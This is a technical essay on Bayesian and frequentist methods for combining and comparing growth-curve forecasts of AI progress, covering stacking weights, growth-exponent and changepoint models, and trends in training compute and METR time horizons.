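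Weights chosen to forecast tomorrow's return may not suit a forecast of next year's. *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* (2023) estimates separate weights for forecasts of US inflation one quarter and one year ahead. Separate weights matter even more for growth curves. After ten measurements in the earlier twelve-point series, the line and the parabola forecast the next quarter about equally well, but the parabola does better a year ahead. The parabola should therefore get more weight in longer forecasts.

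But a three-year series allows few checks of one-year forecasts and none of five-year ones. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) partly helps by letting weights vary with the conditions of a forecast while sharing information between conditions. If forecast length is one of the conditions, the many short forecasts could steady the weights for the few longer ones. The method can also count recent results more heavily. It can handle a change in the mix of conditions as long as the new ones could have appeared in the training data, but a three-year record can't include any five-year forecasts to train on.

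### Unstable weights and how a prior steadies them

Twelve measurements are too few to estimate stacking weights precisely. In the two-curve example, seven measurements favoured the line and five favoured the quadratic, which gave the line a weight of 75%. If six had favoured the line, its weight would have been 50%, and if eight had, 100%. If each new measurement independently had a seven-in-twelve chance of favouring the line, stacking would give one curve all the weight in 46% of repeated sets of twelve, and that curve would be the quadratic in about a sixth of those cases.

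The reason is that the stacking score hardly changes with the weights. Any weight on the line between about 15% and 100% scores within one point of the best. Geweke and Amisano saw the same thing with thousands of observations. Their weights fluctuated "violently" at the start of the sample. When they optimised the weights over the whole sample, only three of the six models received any, and giving those three equal weights scored 2 points higher than recomputing all six weights daily. (That comparison flatters equal weights a little, because the choice of the three models used the whole sample.)

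Optimised weights often fail to beat equal ones, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated a case in which the best weights were 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage over equal weights less than half the time. They recommend estimating the weights and the models' parameters together. But in simulations by Yao and colleagues with only 4 to 50 observations, this joint estimation predicted worse than stacking and took about 30 times as long.

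For a short series, a prior on the weights is more practical. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which covers all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. With its parameter λ at 1, every set is equally likely, and larger values favour nearly equal weights. The analyst multiplies this prior by the exponential of the stacking objective and uses the average weight under the resulting posterior, rather than the peak. For two curves the line's weight becomes:

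| Measurements favouring the line, out of 12 | BMA | Plain stacking | Stacking, λ = 1 | Stacking, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 41% | 47% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 80% | 75% | 59% | 53% |
| 8 | 94% | 100% | 67% | 56% |

One measurement now moves the weight by about 9 points with λ = 1 and about 3 with λ = 5, instead of 25. *BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) introduced software that estimates the posterior. At the time, the R package loo and its Python counterpart ArviZ returned only the optimised weights.

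However, the prior partly reintroduces the problem with duplicate curves. If the analyst adds the near-identical power law and keeps λ at 1 for all three curves, the line's average weight drops from 59% to 43%, because two thirds of the prior weight now goes to accelerating curves. Grouping similar curves before setting the prior avoids this.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) pulls the stacking weights towards those of BMA instead of towards equal weights. Its combined forecasts were as accurate as BMA's on held-out data and spread the weight over more models. Even with regularisation, stacking can still perform poorly on small datasets, according to *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions* (2026). With data from a dozen AI models, a gap between fitted weights such as 60% and 40% means very little, so a forecaster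 should check whether the conclusion holds under equal weights.

### What a weight means

Yao, Pirš and colleagues show that when the curves' predictions are far apart, a curve's stacking weight is close to the probability that it will give the next measurement a higher density than any rival does. In the two-curve example, the line gives the higher density seven times in twelve, or 58%. Its weight is 75% because the densities differ only by a factor of two; with a factor of 100, the weight would be 58.5%. A stacking weight is not the probability that a curve is true, so the 64% weight on Korenblit's trend with a breakpoint did not make a break 64% probable.

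A weight also doesn't measure how much a curve contributes. In Geweke and Amisano's pool, removing the model with the smallest positive weight lowered the score by 31 points, while removing the one with the largest weight lowered it by only 16, because other models could replace it. A model can even have the best individual score and get no weight. In one of their examples, the first model gives each of two outcomes a density of 0.4. Two other models each give a different outcome 1.0 and the remaining one 0.1. The first model has the best score on its own, but an equal mixture of the other two gives both outcomes 0.55, and adding the first model would lower that.

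A model with a small weight can also greatly affect a long forecast. With weights of 90% and 10% on Moss's linear and quadratic trends for METR's time horizon, the chance that the 50% horizon reaches 125 years by the end of 2030 is about 9%, and the quadratic trend accounts for 98% of that chance. Raising the quadratic's weight to 20% would almost double the chance, and a dozen measurements could never rule out that change in weight.

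### One distribution for the crossing date

To combine forecasts of when a quantity will cross a threshold, the forecaster averages the probabilities that it has crossed by each date:

P(crossed by t) = Σ w_k P(crossed by t | M_k).

A computer picks curve k with probability w_k, draws parameters from that curve's posterior, and records the date the curve crosses the threshold, or "never" if it levels off below it. Repeating this thousands of times gives the whole distribution of crossing dates.

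The table does this for the 125-year threshold, with equal weights on the four trends in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The percentages are approximate because they assume that the time from December 2025 to each trend's crossing is log-normally distributed, matched to Moss's 95% interval. The saturating trend almost never crosses the threshold, so its probability of crossing is set to zero throughout.

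| Crossed by the end of | Linear | Quadratic | Power law | Saturating | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0% | 11% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| 2029 | 0% | 51% | 27% | 0% | 20% |
| 2030 | under 1% | 84% | 66% | 0% | 38% |
| 2031 | 18% | 96% | 89% | 0% | 51% |
| 2033 | 99% | over 99% | 99% | 0% | 75% |

The combined median is around the end of 2031. Leaving out the saturating trend would make it a year earlier. This is easy to do by accident when averaging dates, because a trend without a crossing date can't be included in the average. The saturating trend's 25% chance of never crossing also means the combined distribution has no finite mean.

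When every curve crosses the threshold, the combined mean date is the weighted average of the separate means. Moss used this for an 80% horizon of 125 years, weighting the quadratic and the power law equally, and got a mean of roughly April 2031 for a random task of that length. Interval endpoints can't be averaged this way. Averaging those of the linear and quadratic intervals for the 50% horizon gives January 2030 to January 2033, but the true 95% interval for an equal mixture runs from about September 2028 to August 2033, because it includes both the disagreement between the trends and the uncertainty within each.

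Averaging parameters is worse, because the result depends on how the forecaster parameterizes the curve. Suppose one exponential doubles every 4 months and another every 12, with equal weights. Over five years they predict 15 and 5 doublings. Averaging the doubling times gives 8 months and so 7.5 doublings, averaging the growth rates gives 10 doublings, and averaging the predicted levels gives about 14. Neither curve predicts any of these. Averaging parameters across different families may not make sense, because a line has no ceiling to average with a logistic's, and the slope b of a parabola is its growth rate only at the date the analyst chose as zero.

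A single curve should also generate each entire simulated path. If horizons pass one month during 2027, nearly all the paths consistent with that result come from the quadratic and the power law, and the forecast date for reaching 125 years moves to about 2029 or 2030. A forecaster who had combined the curves separately at each threshold could not make that update.

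## Families of curves that contain the rivals as special cases

Model averaging treats exponential and superexponential growth as separate hypotheses, each with its own weight. A forecaster can instead write one equation with a parameter that sets the shape of the curve, and estimate that parameter from the data. One value of the parameter gives exponential growth, values on one side of it give slower growth, and values on the other side give faster growth.

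### The growth exponent

The simplest such equation is

dy/dt = ry^p,

where p is the growth exponent. The proportional growth rate is ry^(p−1), so each doubling of y multiplies it by 2^(p−1). With p = 1.1, every doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and with p = 0.9 about 7% more.

Moving the y terms to one side and integrating from a starting level y₀ gives

(y^(1−p) − y₀^(1−p)) / (1 − p) = rt

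for any p other than 1. The solutions are:

| Exponent | Solution | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1 | y = (y₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)rt)^(1/(1−p)) | grows like a power of t, for example t² when p = 0.5 |
| p = 1 | y = y₀e^(rt) | constant doubling time |
| p above 1 | same formula as for p below 1 | infinite at a finite date |

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks as time passes. It reaches zero, and y becomes infinite, at

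T = 1 / ((p − 1)g),

where g = ry₀^(p−1) is the proportional growth rate at the start. For a quantity that now doubles twice a year, the singularity is 72 years away if p = 1.01 but only seven years away if p = 1.1. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* gives an estimate equivalent to p of about 1.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BCE, and David Roodman has built a version of the equation with random shocks.

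### Adding a ceiling

Tsoularis (2001), in *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*, collects the S-shaped curves that biologists use into one equation:

dy/dt = ry^p (1 − (y/K)^β)^γ.

Setting p, β and γ to 1 gives the ordinary logistic. If only β is free, the result is the curve that F. J. Richards fitted to plant growth in 1959:

y = K(1 + ((K/y₀)^β − 1)e^(−βrt))^(−1/β).

Its inflection point is at K/(1 + β)^(1/β), which is 50% of the ceiling K for the logistic (β = 1), 63% for β = 3, and close to 37% when β is near zero.

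β also determines how early a ceiling visibly slows growth. When a quantity has reached a tenth of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate is 10% below r under the logistic (β = 1), 0.1% below if β = 3, and 79% below if β = 0.1. Fitting an ordinary logistic therefore means assuming how much a given ceiling should already have slowed growth.

If p is above 1, the proportional growth rate first rises and then falls as the curve levels off, so a rising rate today is compatible with a plateau later. With β = γ = 1, the rate peaks when y reaches K(p − 1)/p, which is a sixth of the ceiling K when p = 1.2. If the rate is still rising in that case, the ceiling must be more than six times the current level.

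### A power law in time has a different tail

Moss's power-law trend belongs to another family, in which the logarithm itself follows a power of time:

log2 y = a + bt^k.

Here k = 1 is the exponential and k above 1 is superexponential, but the curve stays finite at every date. Suppose a trend began three years ago, has k = 1.5, and is now growing at two doublings a year. A curve with a growth exponent of p = 1.12 has the same current level, growth rate and curvature. Their forecasts, in doublings from today, are:

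| Years ahead | Power law in time, k = 1.5 | Growth exponent, p = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 16.8 | infinite |

The families also differ in how they represent growth slower than exponential. Curves with k between 0 and 1 eventually overtake every fixed power of time, while curves with p below 1 grow no faster than a fixed power.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a general test for singularities. If dy/dt = f(y), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(y) from the current level upward, and there is a singularity only if that integral is finite. It is finite for f(y) = y^p whenever p is above 1. For f(y) = y ln y, which is also superexponential, the integral is infinite, and y grows as the exponential of an exponential. A forecaster who fits y^p and estimates p above 1 therefore gets a singularity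 partly because that form allows no other kind of superexponential growth.

### A prior on the exponent

A prior on the exponent p replaces the prior odds between curves. For instance, a normal prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes slowing and accelerating growth equally likely and gives exponents above 1.2 a 16% probability. Arguments about how much AI speeds up AI research might justify a different centre.

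The twelve quarterly measurements with a hidden bend show how this works. In the middle of the window, curvature and exponent are related by

c = ½ ln 2 × (p − 1)b²,

where b is the growth rate there in doublings a year. With b = 2 this is c = 1.39(p − 1), so the best-fitting curvature of 0.3 corresponds to p of about 1.2, with a standard error of 0.16. Adding the normal prior, and flat priors on the level and the average growth rate, gives a posterior for p with a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.12. The probability that p is above 1 is about 85%.

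The next table shows five percentiles of that posterior, with the other parameters set to their best values for each p. The figures are approximate.

| Percentile | p | Doublings in the next year | Years from the end of the window to the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.97 | 1.8 | never |
| 25th | 1.04 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 50th | 1.13 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 75th | 1.21 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 90th | 1.28 | 8.2 | 1.3 |

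Slightly more than half of the posterior probability is on curves that become infinite within five years, but the measurements came from a parabola, which stays finite and rises by 22 doublings in that time. More data from the parabola would not fix this, because no curve in the family has its shape.

The prior pulls the estimate towards p = 1, an effect that statisticians call shrinkage. The estimate's distance from 1 is multiplied by

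τ² / (τ² + s²),

where τ is now the prior's standard deviation and s is the standard error from the data. With τ = 0.05 the posterior mean is about 1.02, and with τ = 1 it is about 1.21. Widening the prior therefore moves the answer towards the best fit. In the Bayes factor, a wider prior instead made the exponential look better and better. The forecast still depends heavily on τ, since the singularity is about 35 years after the window with p = 1.02 and about two years after it with p = 1.21.

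A continuous prior on p gives zero probability to every single value, including p = 1, which is exactly exponential growth. An analyst who considers exactly exponential growth a serious possibility has to add a point mass at p = 1. If the point mass has half the prior probability, it has about 48% after the twelve measurements. Without a point mass, the analyst can ask whether p is within 0.05 of 1. The probability of that goes from 20% before the data to 19% after, so the measurements are nearly uninformative on both questions.

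Whether to put a point mass on p = 1 depends partly on the form of the growth equation. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because an exponent would have to equal exactly 1 to produce it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this argument assumes the power-law form. The decision also depends on how progress is measured. In chess, a rating that rises steadily corresponds to odds of winning that grow exponentially, so the same progress has p = 0 when measured by rating and p = 1 when measured by odds.

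### Early epidemics

Standard epidemic models assume that an outbreak grows exponentially at first. In *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase*, Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015) tested this by fitting the growth-exponent equation, with y as the cumulative number of cases, to the early phase of 20 outbreaks. The growth exponent p averaged 0.61. It was 0.98 for the 1918 influenza pandemic in San Francisco (95% interval 0.91 to 1.0) and 0.14 for Ebola in Bomi, Liberia (0 to 0.37). They suggest that growth was slower than exponential because people mostly infect others within small groups, change their behaviour, or benefit from early control measures.

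In 13 of the 20 outbreaks, the interval for p excludes 1. The other seven intervals all end at 1.0 because Viboud and colleagues did not allow higher values, so the study could not have detected superexponential growth, and its average p is somewhat too low. Some of the intervals are implausibly narrow. The one for AIDS in New York runs from 0.57 to 0.58 because it allows only for random variation in case counts, which is tiny when there are thousands of cases.

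The exponent of a total can differ from the exponents of its parts. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–15 at first seemed to grow exponentially, but Viboud and colleagues found in earlier work that it consisted of local outbreaks that started at different times and each grew slower than exponentially.

The results also show why r is hard to interpret on its own. In Sierra Leone, the Ebola outbreak in Kenema had r = 2.38 and p = 0.21, while the one in Bo had r = 0.08 and p = 0.97. Kenema's r is about 30 times as high, but at 100 cumulative cases the proportional growth rate, r × 100^(p−1), is 0.063 in Kenema and 0.070 in Bo. Within a single short series, a lower r with a higher p likewise gives nearly the same curve over the observed range.

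This trade-off comes from the limits of the data. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) proved in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* that perfect measurements of new cases would determine both r and p. With noisy data, parameters can remain uncertain even when the curve fits well. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, using exponential, growth-exponent and generalised logistic models, among others. Parameter uncertainty generally fell as the series grew longer and tended to rise when they estimated several parameters together.

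Choosing how to set the starting level involves a further trade-off. Viboud and colleagues fixed it at the first observation. If that observation is too low, the fitted curve must rise faster at first and then slow down, which lowers p. Estimating the starting level along with r and p allows for this error but widens the intervals. *Estimating human-to-human transmissibility of hepatitis A virus* estimated all three for a school outbreak in China.

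Replacing r with the growth rate at a date in the middle of the series can reduce the trade-off between r and p. It also makes the priors easier to choose. The units of r depend on p, so a prior on r that seems reasonable when y is in minutes can imply absurd growth rates when y is in hours.

### A century of information technology

Two years before their study of 62 technologies, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, applied an equivalent family to six measures of computing progress. These covered data storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the six series began in the nineteenth century. Their formula was

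y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where λ = 1 − p. Zero is therefore the exponential, and negative values are hyperbolic.

Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlated errors and still found a negative, statistically significant estimate of λ in all six series. In this family, the doubling time falls by (p − 1) ln 2 years each year, which would be about 33 days a year for p = 1.13. The singularity date is when the doubling time reaches zero, but the standard errors were too large for the estimated dates to mean much.

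The data also could not show which superexponential curve was right. Two exponentials joined at a breakpoint had a better BIC than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and a double exponential had a worse BIC than the hyperbola in four. Nagy and colleagues considered these differences too small to rank the curves, and warned that every comparison used the same data the curves had been fitted to.

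Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) argue in a companion abstract, *The singularity as a phase transition*, that a fitted singularity is best read as a date before which the trend must change. Their example is a hyperbola that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted to world population in 1960, with a singularity on 13 November 2026. Falling fertility pulled population growth off that curve long before that date. The growth-exponent equation could not have predicted the slowdown, because it keeps p constant and has no ceiling.

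### Splines and Gaussian processes

An analyst who distrusts every fixed formula can use a more flexible trend. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves in which the values at any set of dates are jointly normal. A simple trend of this kind is

log2 y = a + bt + u(t),

where u(t) is a Gaussian process with mean zero and the correlation between two dates is e^(−|t − t′|/ρ). The deviation u can follow almost any bend in the data. But if the curve is d doublings above the line at the end of the data, the forecast τ years later is only de^(−τ/ρ) doublings above it. With ρ = 1 year, a gap of 0.45 doublings shrinks to 0.17 after one year and 0.003 after five.

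The forecast returns to the straight line because values of u at distant dates are nearly unrelated under the prior, so the measurements carry almost no information about u five years later. Other common correlation functions can continue a bend for a while, but their forecasts eventually return to the line for the same reason. If the analyst leaves out the slope b, the forecast returns to a constant level instead, which means predicting a decline for a growing series.

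A *spline* consists of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. The usual smoothing spline penalises changes in slope, and a Bayesian can interpret the penalty as a prior. Past the last measurement, the curve with the smallest penalty is a straight line that continues the final slope. On a log scale, this line represents exponential growth at the latest rate. Even if the spline matched the true curve of the twelve-point series perfectly, its final slope would be 2.9 doublings a year, so it would forecast 14.5 doublings over five years, while the true curve rises by 22. Penalising changes in curvature instead would make the spline continue as a parabola, so choosing a penalty in effect means choosing a growth curve for the forecast.

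Within the range of the data, flexible trends can still reveal a kink or a temporary slowdown that a three-parameter curve misses. An analyst can combine them with a growth-exponent curve, as Nagy and colleagues did by modelling the deviations from their hyperbola as a Gaussian process. Temporary deviations then have less influence on the estimate of p, but p still determines the long-term forecast.

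## Changepoints as rivals to smooth acceleration

A growth rate can rise in a single step as well as gradually. A changepoint model treats growth as exponential between changepoints, the dates when the growth rate changes abruptly. On a log scale, this produces connected straight lines with different slopes. Over a few years, such a model can match a superexponential curve almost perfectly, but its long-range forecast is far lower.

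### Two lines that pass for a curve

The invented twelve-point series came from the parabola a + 2t + 0.3t², measured over three years with an error of half a doubling. The best-fitting pair of straight lines that meet in the middle of that window has slopes of 1.55 and 2.45 doublings a year. This broken line stays within 0.11 doublings of the parabola. Twelve measurements typically favour the parabola by a factor of only 1.05, and the laboratory would need about 600 in the same three years to reach 20 to 1.

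After the window, the broken line keeps growing at 2.45 doublings a year, while the parabola's growth rate keeps rising. Over five years the broken line gains 12 doublings and the parabola 22, so the parabola ends up about 900 times higher.

Here too, waiting helps more than measuring more often. The gap is 0.86 doublings one year after the window and 2.2 after two years, so a little new data can usually distinguish smooth acceleration from a single past break. A series of breaks is harder to tell apart from smooth acceleration, because another upward break in those two years would look like the parabola continuing.

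### Averaging over the date of the break

With one break at date D, the model is

log2 y = a + bt + δ × max(0, t − D).

The slope is b before the break and b + δ after it. (Some versions also let the level jump at D.) The analyst needs a prior for the level and slopes, as with any curve, and also one for the date. The marginal likelihood then sums over every possible date:

p(y | one break) = Σ p(D) ∫ p(y | a, b, δ, D) p(a, b, δ) da db dδ.

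For two breaks, the sum runs over pairs of dates. Twelve measurements have 11 gaps between them, so there are 11 possible single breaks and 55 possible pairs. The last part of the model is a prior on the number of breaks, say 50% for none, 35% for one and 15% for two. Bayes' rule then gives posterior probabilities for the number of breaks and their dates.

Suppose growth jumped from one doubling a year to three in the middle of the window, and the twelve measurements fall exactly on the two lines. The analyst still assumes errors of half a doubling, gives δ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treats all eleven break dates as equally likely.

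| Model compared with a single straight line | How much more probable it makes the data |
|---|---|
| Broken line with the best date and slopes | 79 times |
| Break at the true date, averaged over the size of the change | 11 times |
| Break at an unknown date, averaged over size and date | 4.5 times |
| Parabola, with a prior scale of 0.3 on its curvature | 8.7 times |

An analyst who picks the date where the chart seems to bend, and then tests for a break there, will report odds of about 11 to 1 in favour of a break. Averaging over all the candidate dates lowers this to 4.5 to 1, because most of the other dates fit worse. The lower figure is the right one to report, since the analyst had no reason to prefer the true date before seeing the data. The date also remains uncertain after averaging, as the true date and its two neighbours together hold only 59% of the posterior probability.

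The data in the last row were generated with a break, but they favour the parabola over the break model by about 2 to 1, and doubling both prior widths leaves that ratio unchanged. The parabola has no break date, so it avoids the break model's penalty for not knowing when the break occurred. The best-fitting parabola forecasts 35 doublings over the next five years, whereas the true line gives 15.

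Searching for a break also produces false alarms. If growth is exponential throughout, the best of the eleven dates will pass a 5% test designed for a single date in roughly one series in six. The averaged Bayes factor protects against this because its mean over many series with no break is exactly one, so it can reach 20 in at most 5% of them, however many dates the analyst considers. Some non-Bayesian methods include a similar penalty. Ardia, Dufays and Ordás Criado (2023), in *Linking Frequentist and Bayesian Change-Point Methods*, show that a widely used minimum description length criterion for choosing breaks corresponds to the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian model.

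### Many breaks, and breaks in progress

Listing every combination of break dates is practical with twelve points, but not with several breaks in a long series. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, avoided listing them by giving each measurement a hidden label for its regime. The label either stays the same or goes up by one from each measurement to the next. A simulation repeatedly draws the labels and the parameters of each regime. The share of draws in which the label changes at a given date estimates the probability of a break there. Chib also showed how to compute Bayes factors for comparing different numbers of breaks.

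Koop and Potter (2004) point out in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* that the usual prior for this model has an awkward side effect. If the analyst requires exactly two regimes and the series is still in the first at the second-to-last measurement, the break has to come just before the last. With twelve measurements and a 95% chance of staying in the first regime at each step, the prior puts 60% of its probability on a break between the last two measurements. This is a concern when forecasting AI progress, because a break there has the least data to support it but affects the forecast as much as any other.

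Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, wanted to detect breaks as the data arrive. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of measurements since the last break. At each new measurement, every possible run length does one of two things:

- it grows by one, with probability 1 − H;
- it drops to zero because a break has occurred, with probability H.

The hazard, H, is constant if breaks are equally likely at any time. The method multiplies each run length's probability by the new measurement's predictive density under that run length, applies the hazard, and rescales the results to sum to one. The forecast is an average over run lengths. Adams and MacKay tried the method on magnetic readings from a borehole, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and 111 years of British coal-mining disasters.

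Detecting a break in a growth curve would be slow. Suppose breaks come once every three years on average, so the hazard is 1/12 a quarter, and growth has just risen from two doublings a year to three. To make things easy, suppose the forecaster knows both the old line and the size of any change. The prior odds of a break at that date, against none, are 1 to 11. With typical data, the odds rise to about 1 to 6 after two quarters, 1 to 2 after three, and 4 to 1 after a year, by which time the quantity is twice what the old line predicted.

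Adams and MacKay also assume that the parameters before and after a break are unrelated. That suits rock layers, where knowing one layer does little to predict the next. But a capability series keeps its level when its growth rate changes, so a growth model should keep the level continuous across the break.

### Breaks that have not happened yet

Koop and Potter note that models with a few breaks implicitly rule out further breaks after the last one in the data. A forecaster who concludes that the growth trend broke in 2024 and extends the new trend to 2035 is assuming that it will not break again in the next nine years, even though it broke once in the past few.

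The remedy is to put future breaks into the forecast. Say they arrive at random at a rate of λ a year, and each changes the slope by a normal amount with mean zero and standard deviation ω. A break soon after the forecast date has many years to act, so the extra variance τ years ahead is

λω²τ³/3.

The table assumes twelve quarterly measurements since the last break, one new break every three years on average, and ω = 1 doubling a year. Standard deviations are in doublings.

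| Years ahead | Chance of at least one break | Standard deviation, no more breaks | Standard deviation, with future breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 81% | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 2.0 | 10.7 |

Future breaks hardly matter for a forecast one year ahead, but they account for nearly all the uncertainty at ten years. At that horizon, the normal prior also starts to produce absurd results, such as long spells of decline. Letting each break multiply the growth rate by a random factor would prevent these declines.

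If breaks become more frequent and smaller, with λω² held constant, the growth rate approaches a random walk. The forecast distribution keeps the same variance but changes shape. Occasional large breaks give it a sharp peak at the no-break outcome and long tails, whereas a random walk gives a normal distribution. This random walk is the prior behind the ordinary smoothing spline.

Koop and Potter built a model that can represent either extreme or anything in between, and used the data to choose among them. In 57 years of quarterly US growth figures, it found about 40 volatility regimes, where a standard analysis found two. For inflation, the one-break model gave a much narrower forecast than theirs, centred on a higher rate. They also noticed that averaging over possible break dates smooths out the step, so a gradual rise in an estimated growth rate doesn't show that the true rate rose gradually.

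Modellers also have to choose how a new regime relates to earlier ones. In Koop and Potter's model, each regime starts from the previous one and adds a random change. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) instead draws every regime from one common distribution, estimated from past regimes. Its forecasts of US Treasury bill rates beat methods that ignored breaks, particularly over long periods. Interest rates tend to return to familiar levels, but it isn't obvious that AI progress does. If the past slopes were one and three doublings a year, a common distribution centred on two lowers the five-year forecast from 15 doublings to about 12.4.

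Breaks may also tend to go in one direction. If they change the slope by m on average, the mean forecast bends away from the straight line by λmτ²/2, a parabola with curvature λm/2. If breaks come once every three years and raise the slope by an average of 1.8 doublings a year, the curvature is 0.3, the same as in the invented series. The two accounts then differ in detail but give the same long-run forecast, and the main question is whether upward breaks will continue.

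### Eras of training compute

The longest AI series, training compute, has at least one break that nobody disputes. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and divided the history into three trends:

| Trend | Period | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
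| Deep learning, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| Large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |

The speed-up around 2010 is large enough to justify a changepoint even after any reasonable penalty for searching for one. Its date is less clear because there is no visible jump, but starting the new era in 2012 instead changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months.

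The evidence for a separate large-scale trend is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues chose its members by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and they say the data allow other readings. Separating the large-scale models does help explain why earlier estimates differed so much. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for 2012 to 2018, and another analyst's estimate of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, both came from fitting a single trend to a mixture of ordinary models and a few very large ones that started about a hundred times higher. Adding a new kind of model to a series can look like a burst of growth followed by a stall, even if the growth rate of each kind stayed the same.

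In 2024 Epoch AI tested for later breaks, using three times as many compute estimates, up to May of that year. It compared a simple exponential with an exponential that changes slope, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbola. For notable models as a whole, compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and the simple exponential had the best BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the change-of-slope model came out best in 42% of the samples, but the date of the change ranged from 2013 to 2023. This spread suggests that there is no clear break, although Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration.

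By contrast, growth among the ten largest models at any time slowed to 4.2-fold a year around 2018. Adding this change of slope improved the BIC by 21 points, equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 35,000. Epoch AI chose the date with the best BIC, but dividing the Bayes factor by 100 to allow for that search would still leave 350. Correlated errors could weaken the evidence more, since a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring residuals would reduce the Bayes factor to about 14 before any allowance for the search. The fit excludes two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used so much compute that including them would exaggerate the slowdown. Among the largest language models, growth slowed around 2020, after they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

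The clearest breaks since 2010 were downward, and the hyperbola did much worse than a plain exponential for the largest models. Growth since then has been roughly exponential. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

One future break may come around 2027, when Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months. Runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which accounts for part of the growth. If nothing replaced that contribution, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise to 6.5 months. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

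### The speed-up of 2024

Measures of capability give stronger signs of an upward break, though not of its date or size. Tomas Korenblit's 2026 refit of METR's data, made in reply to Moss's reanalysis, put the break in early 2024. The slope of the ability trend rose from 0.41 to 3.14, and the broken line got 64% of the stacking weight against a straight line. Korenblit called this a lean rather than a clear win, because the two lines fit almost equally well. Since the comparison was with a straight line, it is evidence that growth sped up, but not that it did so abruptly.

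Epoch AI had found a much smaller change in METR's horizons, a 40% acceleration dated to October 2024. The gap between this 1.4-fold change and the eightfold change in the other fit suggests that the early slope depends heavily on which old AI models the analyst includes and how the statistical model measures ability. Epoch AI also estimates that the pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024, but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

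If reasoning training caused the break, the index should have sped up when the first reasoning models appeared, but it sped up months earlier. In the scores behind Epoch AI's estimate, the record rose by less than one point in the year after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. It then rose by almost six points between the end of February and late May 2024, and none of the models that set new records was a reasoning model. Some of the "break" may be a recovery from an unusually slow year that followed an unusually good model. The exact dates deserve little weight because GPT-4's score is so uncertain.

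Independent evidence of when the cause occurred would still help, because the analyst could then fix D instead of averaging over it. In the worked example, that would raise the Bayes factor from 4.5 to 11. But Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer, so even a sharp break wouldn't identify which of them mattered. A sudden increase in training compute is an unlikely cause, because training compute grew steadily.

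A proposed cause is more convincing if someone predicted its effect in advance. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month, and he judged that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

Growth within the latest segment is a more direct test. If the index had accelerated smoothly through 8 points a year in early 2023 and 15 in early 2025, its pace would have risen from about 13.5 in September 2024 to 20.5 two years later, averaging 17. Epoch AI instead found a linear rise of 14 points a year over that period. This favours a break, but only modestly, because Epoch AI has re-estimated the scale since the earlier figures. Smooth acceleration would also have differed from a straight line by only 1.2 points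 at either end of the segment, about the error on a single model's score.

METR's time horizons support the same conclusion. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 is no shorter than the roughly three months METR had estimated for models since 2024, although the tasks changed between the two estimates. But the new segment may already be ending. Globaia reports that METR estimates Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Another break of that size would make two upward breaks in under three years, and forecasters would have much less reason to expect the next straight line to last.

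## Averaging forecasts when one curve reaches infinity at a finite date

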